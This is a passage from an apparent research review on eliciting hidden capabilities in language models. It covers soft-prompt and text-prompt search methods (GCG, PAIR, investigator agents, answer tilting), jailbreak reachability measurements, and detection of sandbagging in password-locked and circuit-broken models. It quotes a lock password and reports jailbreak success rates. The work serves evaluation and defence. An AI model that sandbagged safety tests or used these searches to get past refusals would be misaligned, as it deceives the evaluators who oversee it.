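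Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found more successes without training. They took two-layer transformers with random weights and tuned only the first and last steps: the vectors that represent each token and each position in the input, and the final layer that converts the result into token scores. The networks scored 100% on new examples of four tasks:

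- adding two ten-digit numbers
- adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence
- judging whether brackets in a sequence were correctly paired

Tuning the final layer goes beyond searching over inputs, so the variant that tunes only the input vectors is more relevant here. It still scored 100% on three of the tasks. On the remainders task, it got 68.3% of the tuning examples right but only 1.2% of new ones, so it had mostly memorized answers. The width of the vectors also mattered. With vectors of 16 numbers instead of 1,024, tuning both the input vectors and the final layer scored only 27% on ten-digit addition.

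This search is more powerful than a normal soft prompt, because it changes the representation of every token instead of adding a few vectors. But Hsu and Lai's theorem supports the same conclusion for added vectors, and they extend it to networks whose first and last steps are also random.

Zhong and Andreas interpret their result to mean that the random network can already do these tasks and needs only a suitable encoding of its inputs. One could equally say that tuning the encoding created the ability. Both descriptions fit every measurement, and which is better depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who asks what a network can be made to compute may credit it with long addition, but passing the test doesn't show what a developer's training has put into a model, since an untrained network passes it too.

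### New questions and control models

A defence against stored answers is to tune one prompt on some questions and test it on others. This worked in the remainders task, where the score on the tuning examples looked respectable but the score on new ones showed that it was misleading. A high score on the tuning questions alone is weak evidence of ability, because a vector that can hold hundreds of random words can also hold hundreds of answers.

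But random networks passed this test on the other tasks, so passing it doesn't rule out that the prompt supplied the method. The test is less convincing when the method is short, because a prompt can easily contain a short rule, such as one for pairing brackets. No short rule produces a thousand separate facts about viruses. If a tester tunes a prompt on 500 of these facts and the model then answers questions about the other 500 correctly, those answers must have come from the weights, because they weren't in the tuning data.

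That conclusion holds only if the two sets are truly separate. If questions in both sets depend on the same fact, the prompt can carry that fact from one set to the other. It can also carry over a pattern in the answers. For example, if the longest option is usually correct, a model whose prompt makes it choose that option will do well on new questions without any knowledge of viruses.

Shuffling the answers to the tuning questions is a useful control because it leaves nothing general to learn, so the prompt can fit the shuffled answers only by storing them. The score on the tuning questions then measures how much this prompt can store, and the score on new questions should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the test has a flaw. Kuratov and colleagues used random words for much the same purpose with text.

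A tester can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy does as well, the result isn't evidence that training produced the ability. If it does much worse, the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because random networks may be hard to search. Both outcomes occurred in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, where reading digits appeared to depend on training in five of the networks but not in the sixth. As with image generators, a copy trained without the relevant material would be a fairer comparison, but it would take much more compute.

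### Prompts shorter than their outputs

When the tester wants one exact text, there are no new questions to ask. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, instead compare the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (tokens in the output) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly)

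They usually count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A user can get almost any model to print almost any text by asking it to repeat the text, but that prompt is longer than the output, so the ratio is below 1. If a ten-token prompt produces a fifty-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model.

The program searches for the shortest prompt by starting with five random tokens and using gradients to choose which ones to swap. If it gets the exact text, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it tries again with five more and allows more steps. Since it may miss a shorter prompt that works, the ratio it reports is a lower bound.

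In one example, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quotation and added two optimised tokens to the request. The model produced a quotation about madness and genius that was more than ten times as long as the added tokens. When they instructed the model not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but it produced the same quotation after a different short addition. The ratio of text length to added tokens was low for texts posted online after the model's training, as it should be for texts the model was not trained on.

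A ratio only slightly above 1 is weak evidence, because a model that predicts English well needs fewer hints for any English text. If a vocabulary allows 17 bits per token and a model is uncertain about unfamiliar prose by only 3 bits per token, a prompt could in principle be between five and six times shorter than a text the model had never seen. For such cases, Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold, such as the ratio achieved by an ordinary compression program or by another model that hasn't seen the text. They also exclude procedures such as "Count from 1 to 1000", which has an enormous ratio even though the model doesn't need to have memorised the list.

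The ratio doesn't work for soft prompts if the tester counts vectors as tokens. Kuratov and colleagues' single vector would then score 1,568 on a text the model had never seen. Counting bits fixes this. The text needs at most 26,600 bits and the vector holds 65,536, which gives a ratio of about 0.4. By this measure, the prompt was larger than its output, so its success isn't evidence that the model had memorised the text.

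### Excess description length

Most abilities aren't fixed texts, and for these a tester would like to know how much a model had to learn from the examples before it could do the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this. The measure was designed for fine-tuning, which raises the same question of whether training drew out an ability or taught it.

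The measure treats the loss as a cost. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an efficient code based on its predictions needs −log₂(p) bits to communicate that answer. A surprising answer is expensive, and an expected one is nearly free. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over n training examples. For each question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, ℓ is the loss under θᵢ₋₁, the model's parameters just before it trains on that example. L_test(θ*) is the average loss on new examples once training has finished. The sum is therefore the total loss over the course of training, and the second term is the total loss the finished model would have on n new examples. The difference is the information that the model learned and can use on new examples.

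Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which takes 2 bits per answer to encode, and both end at 0.2 bits per new answer. The first model guesses for ten questions and then suddenly improves to 0.2 bits for each of the rest. Encoding all its training answers takes 20 + 198 = 218 bits. The finished model would need 200, so the EDL is 18 bits. For the second model, the bits per answer fall in a straight line from 2 to 0.2 over the 1,000 questions, so the total is 1,100 bits and the EDL is 900. Both models finish with the same score, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information. We'd suspect that the first could nearly do the task before training.

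Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how the measure behaves. In one, every answer is random. With four equally likely options, encoding each training answer takes 2 bits. Encoding each new answer after training also takes 2 bits, because nothing in the training answers helps predict it. For 1,000 questions, the EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0, even if the model memorises every training answer.

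According to Donoway and colleagues, drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one have different effects on the EDL per example. When the ability already exists, the first few examples carry most of the useful information, so the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When the model must learn many separate pieces first, the EDL per example can rise for a while, because early examples don't help much until the model has learned the other pieces.

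Experiments on fine-tuning support the distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough. In a test that Donoway and colleagues summarise, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, and then fine-tuned it on the main task. The earlier training reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is strong evidence because the researchers knew which models had the skill.

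A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A model could learn from a handful of examples that the answer is always the second option, and the EDL would be tiny. The measure is informative only for tasks that no short rule can solve, and the same condition applies to trusting a test on new questions. EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a tester makes smaller adjustments after each example, the model may take longer to improve, which raises the EDL even though the model's initial abilities are the same.

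### From fine-tuning to input search

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats tuning a soft prompt as one kind of fine-tuning for a specific capability. This makes sense for measuring information, because the formula for EDL requires only a set of adjustable numbers, a record of the losses and some new examples. A tester can let θ stand for the numbers in the soft prompt and calculate EDL the same way. The controls with shuffled answers and untrained networks also apply.

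The numerical thresholds may not carry over to soft prompts. Donoway and colleagues report that methods which adjust only a small set of weights begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per adjustable number when the model already has the ability, and at 1 bit or more when it has to be taught. A number in a soft prompt affects the model differently than a weight does, and they didn't measure the thresholds for prompts.

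Fine-tuning results suggest that soft prompts are often much larger than they need to be. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so even the shortest soft prompt has far more than 100. A tester could allow the vector to vary in only 10 or 100 randomly chosen directions. Success would then be stronger evidence that the model already had the ability, because 100 numbers of 16 bits can hold at most 1,600 bits.

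Fine-tuning can change how every layer works, so if it fails with good data and plenty of computing time, the model probably wasn't close to having the ability. A failed soft prompt is weaker evidence, because the model may have the ability even if changing the input can't bring it out. But if a soft prompt succeeds, it shows that the original weights can produce the behaviour. Successful fine-tuning doesn't show this, so Nordby prefers soft prompts for testing what an unchanged model can do.

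An ordinary user still can't do what the tester does, because they can type words but can't enter vectors. Nordby notes that, in principle, some text prompt often has a similar effect to a given soft prompt. Finding that text prompt is harder than finding the soft prompt, because a token can't change by a small amount, so the search has to jump from one word to another.

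## Searching for text prompts

Suppose a tester has a twenty-token prompt that almost works, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Changing one token gives about a million other prompts, and changing two gives about 475 billion. Gradients help less here than with a soft prompt because they describe the effect of small changes. They give only a rough guess about the effect of replacing one token with another, so the tester has to run the model to find out.

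Most methods search among texts from the start, because a tuned soft prompt may stop working when each of its vectors is replaced with the nearest token. A tuned vector may be far from every token.

### Gradients, rewriting and training

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes a prompt token by token to make a chosen text more likely. In each round, it uses gradients to pick promising token replacements, tests some of them on the model and keeps the best. Bhargava and colleagues' search for reachable tokens and Schwarzschild and colleagues' search for short prompts worked in much the same way. The prompts these searches find are usually gibberish.

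PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in the same year, has a second language model write the prompts. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge, usually another model, scores the answer. The second model then uses the answer and the score to write a better prompt. A related method, TAP, develops several prompts at once and drops the weakest. Both methods produce prompts in ordinary sentences and work on chatbots whose weights are secret.

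GCG and PAIR run a new search for each goal. A tester can instead train an investigator, a language model that learns to write prompts for many goals.

| Search | What it tries to increase | Access to the target | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Probability of a chosen text | Weights | Mostly unreadable |
| Rewriting by another model | Judge's score | Answers | Readable |
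| Trained investigator | Probability of a chosen text, or judge's score, across many goals | Token probabilities or answers, with many queries during training | Readable |

Readable prompts are more useful for studying ordinary use, because ordinary users don't type gibberish. They are also harder to block. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that developers can easily detect the gibberish that GCG tends to find.

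### Investigator models

Li and colleagues trained investigators mainly against Llama-3.1-8B. The goal could be an exact text or a description that the answer had to fit. For exact texts, training had three stages:

1. The researchers gave the target many prompts and recorded its answers. The investigator then learned to guess the prompt from the answer. This is a cheap source of examples, because it is much easier to get an answer from a prompt than to find a prompt for an answer.
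2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each wanted text. Training favoured the ones that made the target more likely to produce it.
3. Further rounds repeated this training but penalised prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would have written.

The last stage was necessary because some investigators learned mainly to prompt the target to repeat the desired text. Such a prompt contains the answer, so it shows nothing about what the target has learned. With the penalty, later investigators used other approaches, such as writing a heading or summary that the desired text would naturally follow.

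On part of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the investigators' prompts succeeded 100% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 98% of the time against a version of Llama-3.3-70B, far more often than GCG's. The investigators also made the target invent facts 85% of the time and brought out more than 80% of a set of strange behaviours based on a psychology manual. Because training selected the prompts for their success, these figures measure how well the investigators search, not how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

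The objective behind this training is closer to a propensity than the success rates suggest. For a wanted text y, it is the average, over prompts x that the investigator writes, of

log p(y | x) − β₁ · log π(x | y) + β₂ · log p(x)

Here p is a probability under the target and π a probability under the investigator. The first term rewards success. The second rewards variety, since it is large when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third rewards prompts to which the target assigns high probability, which keeps them readable.

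Li and colleagues note that when β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is a standard objective from Bayesian statistics. A known property of that objective is that it can never exceed

log Σ p(x) · p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. This is the logarithm of the rate at which the target would produce y if its prompts came from its own distribution of likely text. With those settings, the investigator's score is therefore a lower bound on a propensity. But the reference distribution is the target's own picture of what text looks like, which may differ greatly from what people send it. Li and colleagues use the objective to find prompts, not to estimate rates.

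### The propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, developed a bound for behaviours that are too rare for this kind of training. Most prompts for such a behaviour fail completely and get the same reward, so training can't favour the ones that came close.

Transluce's solution, published in 2025, is to draw answers from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily, often an altered copy of the target. The reward then depends on how well each answer fits the description and on how likely the original target was to write it. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

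R(x, y) = λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

where p is the original target, q is the model that wrote the answer, and λ sets how much the judge's score S matters. In their version, S runs from −100 for a complete failure to 0 for full marks. A prompt can now earn a better reward by making a bad answer slightly less improbable under the original target, even if the target would still almost never write it.

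This reward also gives a bound. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. It follows that, for any prompt x,

log (average of e^(λS) over answers from p) ≥ average of R over answers from q

The left side describes the original target, and a tester can estimate the right side without ever seeing the original target misbehave.

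Suppose every answer from the altered model gets full marks. For half of these answers, the original target's probability is 1/100 of the altered model's, and for the other half it is 1/10,000. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to estimate rates for fixed prompts, would average these ratios and give a rate of about 1 in 198. The propensity bound averages their logarithms and gives 1 in 1,000. This is about five times lower, but a single answer with an enormous ratio affects it much less. If the altered model misses some kinds of bad answer, the bound only gets lower, so it stays valid.

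This lower bound can be extremely loose for long answers. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens twice as likely as the original does, it makes the whole answer 2^200, or about 10^60, times as likely. The original's true rate could be far higher than the bound, because it may show the same behaviour in different words. The altered model therefore needs to stay close to the original.

The bound reflects severity as well as frequency. An answer with full marks counts as 1. If λ is 0.1, an answer that scores −20 counts as e^(−2), or about 0.14, so a model that always scores −20 would average about 0.14 without ever getting full marks. With the same λ, each complete failure counts as about 1/22,000. To learn how often the target gets full marks, a tester must use a λ large enough to make the contribution of all other answers negligible.

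Three further conditions matter in practice:

- The tester must be able to calculate each answer's probability under both models, using the sampling settings that the claim is about.
- The judge must score the answers correctly.
- There must be enough answers to estimate the average of R reliably, because the inequality holds for the true average and a small sample can land above it.

The bound also applies only to the prompts tested. Averaged over an investigator's prompts, it is a lower limit on how often those prompts produce the behaviour. Transluce restricts the investigator to realistic prompts. In its summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, Transluce reports that investigators trained this way found previously unknown problems in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts.

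A realistic prompt may still be very rare. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, says that Transluce's search methods don't show how likely the situations they find are to occur in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users. Axios reported in *Study* (2026) that Transluce has since built such users for conversations about mental health, using anonymised patterns from OpenAI's and Anthropic's users.

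Even a realistic prompt usually has wording that nobody else will ever type, so its relevance to ordinary use depends on whether similar messages have the same effect. Angell and colleagues' experiments with reworded requests show that testers can't assume they do.

### Tilting the model's answers

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses an altered model to find examples of bad behaviour that the original model could plausibly have written. It builds on BLOOM, a program that needs only a description of the behaviour. BLOOM's auditor model invents scenarios where the behaviour might occur, plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and scores the transcript. BLOOM doesn't adapt to the target, so it often misses rare behaviours.

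The extension, WILT, makes two changes. The auditor revises its approach after reading earlier conversations and their scores, much as in PAIR. WILT also tilts the target's answers. At every token, it runs the target twice, once normally and once with added instructions to show the behaviour, and combines the results:

z = log p(token | conversation) + β · log p(token | conversation and instructions)

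The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token scores highest if it is plausible both with and without the instructions to misbehave. Suppose β is 1 and there are two possible tokens. Without the instructions, the first has a probability of 90% and the second 10%, but with them the first has 1% and the second 99%. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.009 for the first and 0.099 for the second, so the tilted model picks the second about 92% of the time. WILT also excludes any token whose probability without the instructions is below a floor.

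Skapars and Manino compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, using 100 scenarios that might lead it to encourage self-harm. All the methods except the single conversation had about the same computing time. The score in the table is the judge's rating of how strongly the model showed the behaviour, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Mean score | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation | 23.5% | 50.4% |
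| Best of eight rounds of ordinary conversations | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Token-by-token search for text to add to the user's message | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Rewriting the user's messages | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Tilting the answers | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Rewriting and tilting together raised the score to 100%. Token-by-token search did worse than trying the ordinary conversation again, although the version tested didn't use gradients and had little time to search. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the combined method beat BLOOM in 30 of 32 cases.

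A score of 100% means that, after several attempts per scenario, the selected conversations all received the judge's highest rating for encouraging self-harm. A model can get this score without encouraging self-harm in every conversation.

The last column is evidence that the results apply to the original model. Tilting could produce text that the original would almost never write, which would show only that a model can follow instructions to misbehave. Skapars and Manino therefore calculate the probability that the unmodified model gives each token of the answer. By that measure, the tilted answers were at least as likely as ordinary ones. They also report that BLOOM without the extension eventually reached the same scores, though it needed many more samples. This is stronger evidence, because those answers came directly from the original model.

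Token probabilities are a weak guide to how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the original model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the first token of a 200-token harmful answer, but the remaining tokens are likely once it does. That first token makes the answer 10,000 times rarer, but lowers the typical (geometric mean) token probability by less than 5%. Whether the model misbehaves in a long answer may depend on one or two tokens, and averaging over all of them hides how unlikely those were. The floor helps by limiting how unlikely any single token can be, but the probabilities of several fairly unlikely tokens can still multiply to a tiny one.

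For a fixed conversation, a tester could estimate a rate from the tilted answers by importance sampling, but would have to include all the answers drawn, not just the highest-scoring ones. The estimate would tend to be too low, because the floor stops the tilted model from writing some answers that the original model can write.

### Susceptibility and search budget

A developer who tests a chatbot with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, sees one answer per prompt. If it is a refusal, harmful answers might still have a total probability of 20%, or of almost nothing. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call this total the harmful reachability of a prompt. For continuations of L tokens, it is

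H(x) = Σ p(y | x), over all continuations y that a judge marks as harmful

An attacker can also change the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore define susceptibility as the highest reachability among the prompts an attacker has considered within a budget of q queries:

susceptibility(q) = max H(x), over the original prompt and those found within q queries

This has the same form as a capability claim, but it gives a curve instead of a single number. At q = 0, the curve describes the direct request. It cannot fall as q grows, and a steep rise means that a little searching is enough to get past the model's refusals.

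They estimated this for four models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful answer to a direct request. The table shows the estimated probability of harm for direct requests and for the best of 18 standard ways of disguising them. The last column, based on repeated sampling, shows the share of requests for which at least one disguised version led to a harmful answer.

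| Model | Direct request | Best of 18 disguises | Requests with any harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |

On direct requests, the hidden probability differed by a factor of about 100 between Llama and Mistral, though the other two models were close to Llama. Disguising the prompts also changed the order of the models. Mistral was about 50 times more likely than the Qwen models to respond harmfully to a direct request, but the best disguised prompts for Mistral worked less well than those for the Qwen models. The two invented chatbots that print addresses differed in the same way.

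Kapoor and colleagues couldn't calculate the probabilities exactly because even short answers have too many possible continuations. Instead, they built a tree that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover 99% of the probability at each step, up to a maximum of two. The tree stops after eight tokens, so it has at most 256 branches.

If two tokens were always enough to cover 99%, the tree would contain at least 92% of the probability. If the best two covered only 80% at each step, it would contain 17%. The rest is unclassified and none of it is counted as harmful, so the result is a lower bound on harm within eight tokens, provided the judge is right. Models differ in how concentrated their predictions are, which could explain part of the gap between them.

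Eight tokens may also show only that the model has started to comply, not whether it goes on to give useful instructions or then refuses. The estimates still had some predictive value. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and disguise, and had a different judge score them. Combinations with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Choosing the disguise with the highest estimate made the success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as choosing one at random.

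The estimates were much less reliable for picking the final prompt in a search. In one experiment, the researchers used them to guide TAP's search against Llama-3.1-8B. The search found at least one successful prompt in 58.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest estimate succeeded in only 24.1%.

Errors by the judge are a particular problem when a search looks for a maximum. If the judge wrongly marks some harmless openings as harmful, the search will tend to select prompts that produce those openings, and more queries give it more chances to find them. The judge for the tree, Qwen2.5-7B, was also one of the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues say their figures depend on the judges they used. The 100% figures in the last column also need caution because, as in Angell and colleagues' test, even rare judge errors add up over the 1,800 answers sampled for each request.

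A curve also depends on how the attacker searches, so a flat curve may mean that the model is hard to attack or only that this search has stopped finding prompts that work. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP guided by the estimates and TAP guided by a judge succeeded about equally often, but not always on the same runs. At least one succeeded on 78.4% of runs, while each alone succeeded on under 60%. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts, since running both doubles the number of queries. But a tester who used only the judge-guided search would have missed successful attacks on about a fifth of the runs.

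### Free and restricted searches

A search over all token strings gives better evidence about capability than a search limited to natural sentences, because it rules out more prompts when it fails. If it finds a short string that produces a long answer, even an unnatural string can't have supplied much of that answer, whereas a soft prompt might have.

The same freedom makes a successful search less informative about ordinary use. Users almost certainly won't type a particular twenty-token string of gibberish unless someone publishes it, while a natural prompt could come from someone who isn't trying to attack the model. But if a search restricted to natural prompts fails, a determined attacker might still succeed with an unnatural one.

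Several of these methods have a setting that controls this trade-off. In Li and colleagues' objective, raising β₂ pushes the investigator towards more ordinary prompts. In WILT, lowering β keeps answers closer to what the original model would write, but the search finds the behaviour less often. A tester could repeat a search at several settings and report how success changes. A behaviour that appears only when the search is almost unrestricted probably matters mainly to people worried about skilled attackers. If it still appears when both prompts and answers must be ordinary, it is worth measuring how often users encounter it.

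## Tests on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by hiding an ability in a model, then trying to bring it out without using what they know about how they hid it. If a method recovers little of the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Much of this work concerns sandbagging, or performing below one's ability on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety evaluation, and some researchers worry that a model might learn to sandbag without anyone intending it.

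### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned a strong model on examples that gave a strong model's answer when the password was present and a much weaker model's answer when it was absent. The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", was placed at both ends of the prompt. Four-fifths of the examples with weak answers had other text in its place, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password.

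The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is the starting point for elicitation. Later papers combine them into a recovery rate:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

This design guarantees that an ordinary text input brings out the ability, and that the input is too short to contain the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the capability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

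"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, maths, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On the first three tasks, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one is only a single letter. Poor demonstrations were much less effective, however many there were. Answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their scores with the password. An evaluator who has only mediocre examples of a dangerous task could therefore badly underestimate a model's ability.

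Unlocking one kind of problem usually unlocked others. Fine-tuning on one category of maths problem worked as well for the other categories as fine-tuning on a mixture. The effect also carried over between programming and maths in a model locked on both, even when each had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on its 64 best answers from that round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

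### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared it with other methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

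The steering in that study added a fixed vector to the activations. Le and colleagues argue that this was the wrong operation. They record a locked model's activations on about 40 questions, once with the password and once without. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, which they scale to length 1. While the model answers without the password, they replace its activations h at a few layers with

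h − (h · v) v + t v

The subtraction removes the part of h along v, and the last term replaces it with t, the amount found along v when the password is present. The paper calls this reference-grafting.

The amount matters because the lock has a threshold. In one locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised the value from −28 towards 68, accuracy stayed low until it reached roughly 30, about 60% of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, leaves it below that threshold. This recovered 34% of the gap on average for this model, while grafting recovered 98%.

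Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, about the same as fine-tuning. Grafting along a random direction or adding random noise to the weights recovered almost nothing.

Grafting gave less consistent results on locks that other people had built. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It had recovered 99% for Le and colleagues' own locked Gemma-2-9B, so the way the lock was built must explain much of the difference. On code, grafting recovered 92% to 105% for three programming models and 39% for a general one.

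The method also needs examples of the model performing honestly. These experiments used the password to get them, but an auditor who has the password can type it and doesn't need the method. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. An auditor also can't take the direction from just any practice model. A direction found by telling a model to answer badly recovered about 0% when Le and colleagues used it on fine-tuned locks.

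*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, a second paper by Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), explains why the choice of layer matters. It proposes that early layers encode along v whether to underperform, and that a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit to v fails if it is made too early, because later layers overwrite it, or too late, because the answer is already determined. Editing at one well-chosen layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs on models sandbagging through prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

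### Circuit-broken models

Hofstätter and colleagues also built a harder lock by adding a second round of training to a password-locked model. This technique, called circuit breaking or representation rerouting, changes what happens in the middle layers when the password is absent. In Tan and colleagues' version, training minimises

α × average of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + average of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h₀ is the activation before this second round, h is the new one, and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term, averaged over prompts without the password, pushes their activations away from the old direction. The second, averaged over prompts with the password, keeps their activations where they were.

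Grafting failed on these models. In Le and colleagues' tests, it recovered −11%, meaning accuracy fell slightly, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password brought accuracy to within four percentage points of the original model's, which shows that the models still had the ability.

A tuned soft prompt recovered at most 2%. This is direct evidence against Nordby's claim that a model can't hide its features from soft prompts. The password's token vectors are themselves a soft prompt that works, so a working one existed if the search allowed enough vectors, but gradient descent didn't find it.

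However, the right input isn't always hard to find. Tan and colleagues stored the intermediate results that a password leaves in the attention layers and replayed them while the model answered a prompt without it. This necessarily restored full accuracy on all their circuit-broken models, because replaying a text's stored results is mathematically equivalent to typing the text. More surprisingly, wrong passwords worked just as well, including one that replaced the word "DEPLOYMENT" with "GALVANIZE" and changed the digits. Leaving out the vertical bars around the password lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. The models seem to respond to the general form of the password, perhaps because Tan and colleagues, unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, didn't include wrong passwords in training. A text search that tried strings of that form could have unlocked them.

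The choice of test also affects the result on circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues grafted the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and seemed to recover 89% of the gap, judging by the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% when counting only coherent answers.

### Editing attention heads

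*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a model change when it sandbags. The researchers linked two attention heads if their outputs tended to vary together across questions, then sorted the heads into groups with many links between their members. When a model sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group. This happened in all four models tested, with each of the four grouping methods.

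They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, at the last token of the prompt. When instructed to answer wrongly, Mistral-24B scored 24% on MMLU with all heads on, 53% with those heads off, and 22% with randomly chosen heads off. A stronger version trains a small adjustment to each chosen head on correct answers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

They also tested several methods on Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Prefilling means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. "Base" and "chat" are versions of Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

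| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustments to chosen heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

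Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise that, on the password-locked models, their method did far better than fine-tuning. But simple prompting, which needs no training, did about as well as their method on those models.

The poor results for fine-tuning conflict with those of Greenblatt and colleagues and of Le and colleagues, possibly because too few examples were used. For models told to sandbag, Niyigaba and colleagues' main comparison used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock multiple-choice questions. If the tests on locked models also used so few, they measure only what fine-tuning can do with a handful of examples, which may be much less than it can do with many.

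The success of prompting may not carry over to other locks either. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locks are a poor test of prompting because they made no special effort to build locks that resist it.

### Unlearned language models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared searches over inputs with changes to the model itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (guessing gives 25%). They applied eight unlearning methods to it, saving eight versions of the model during each, and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65.

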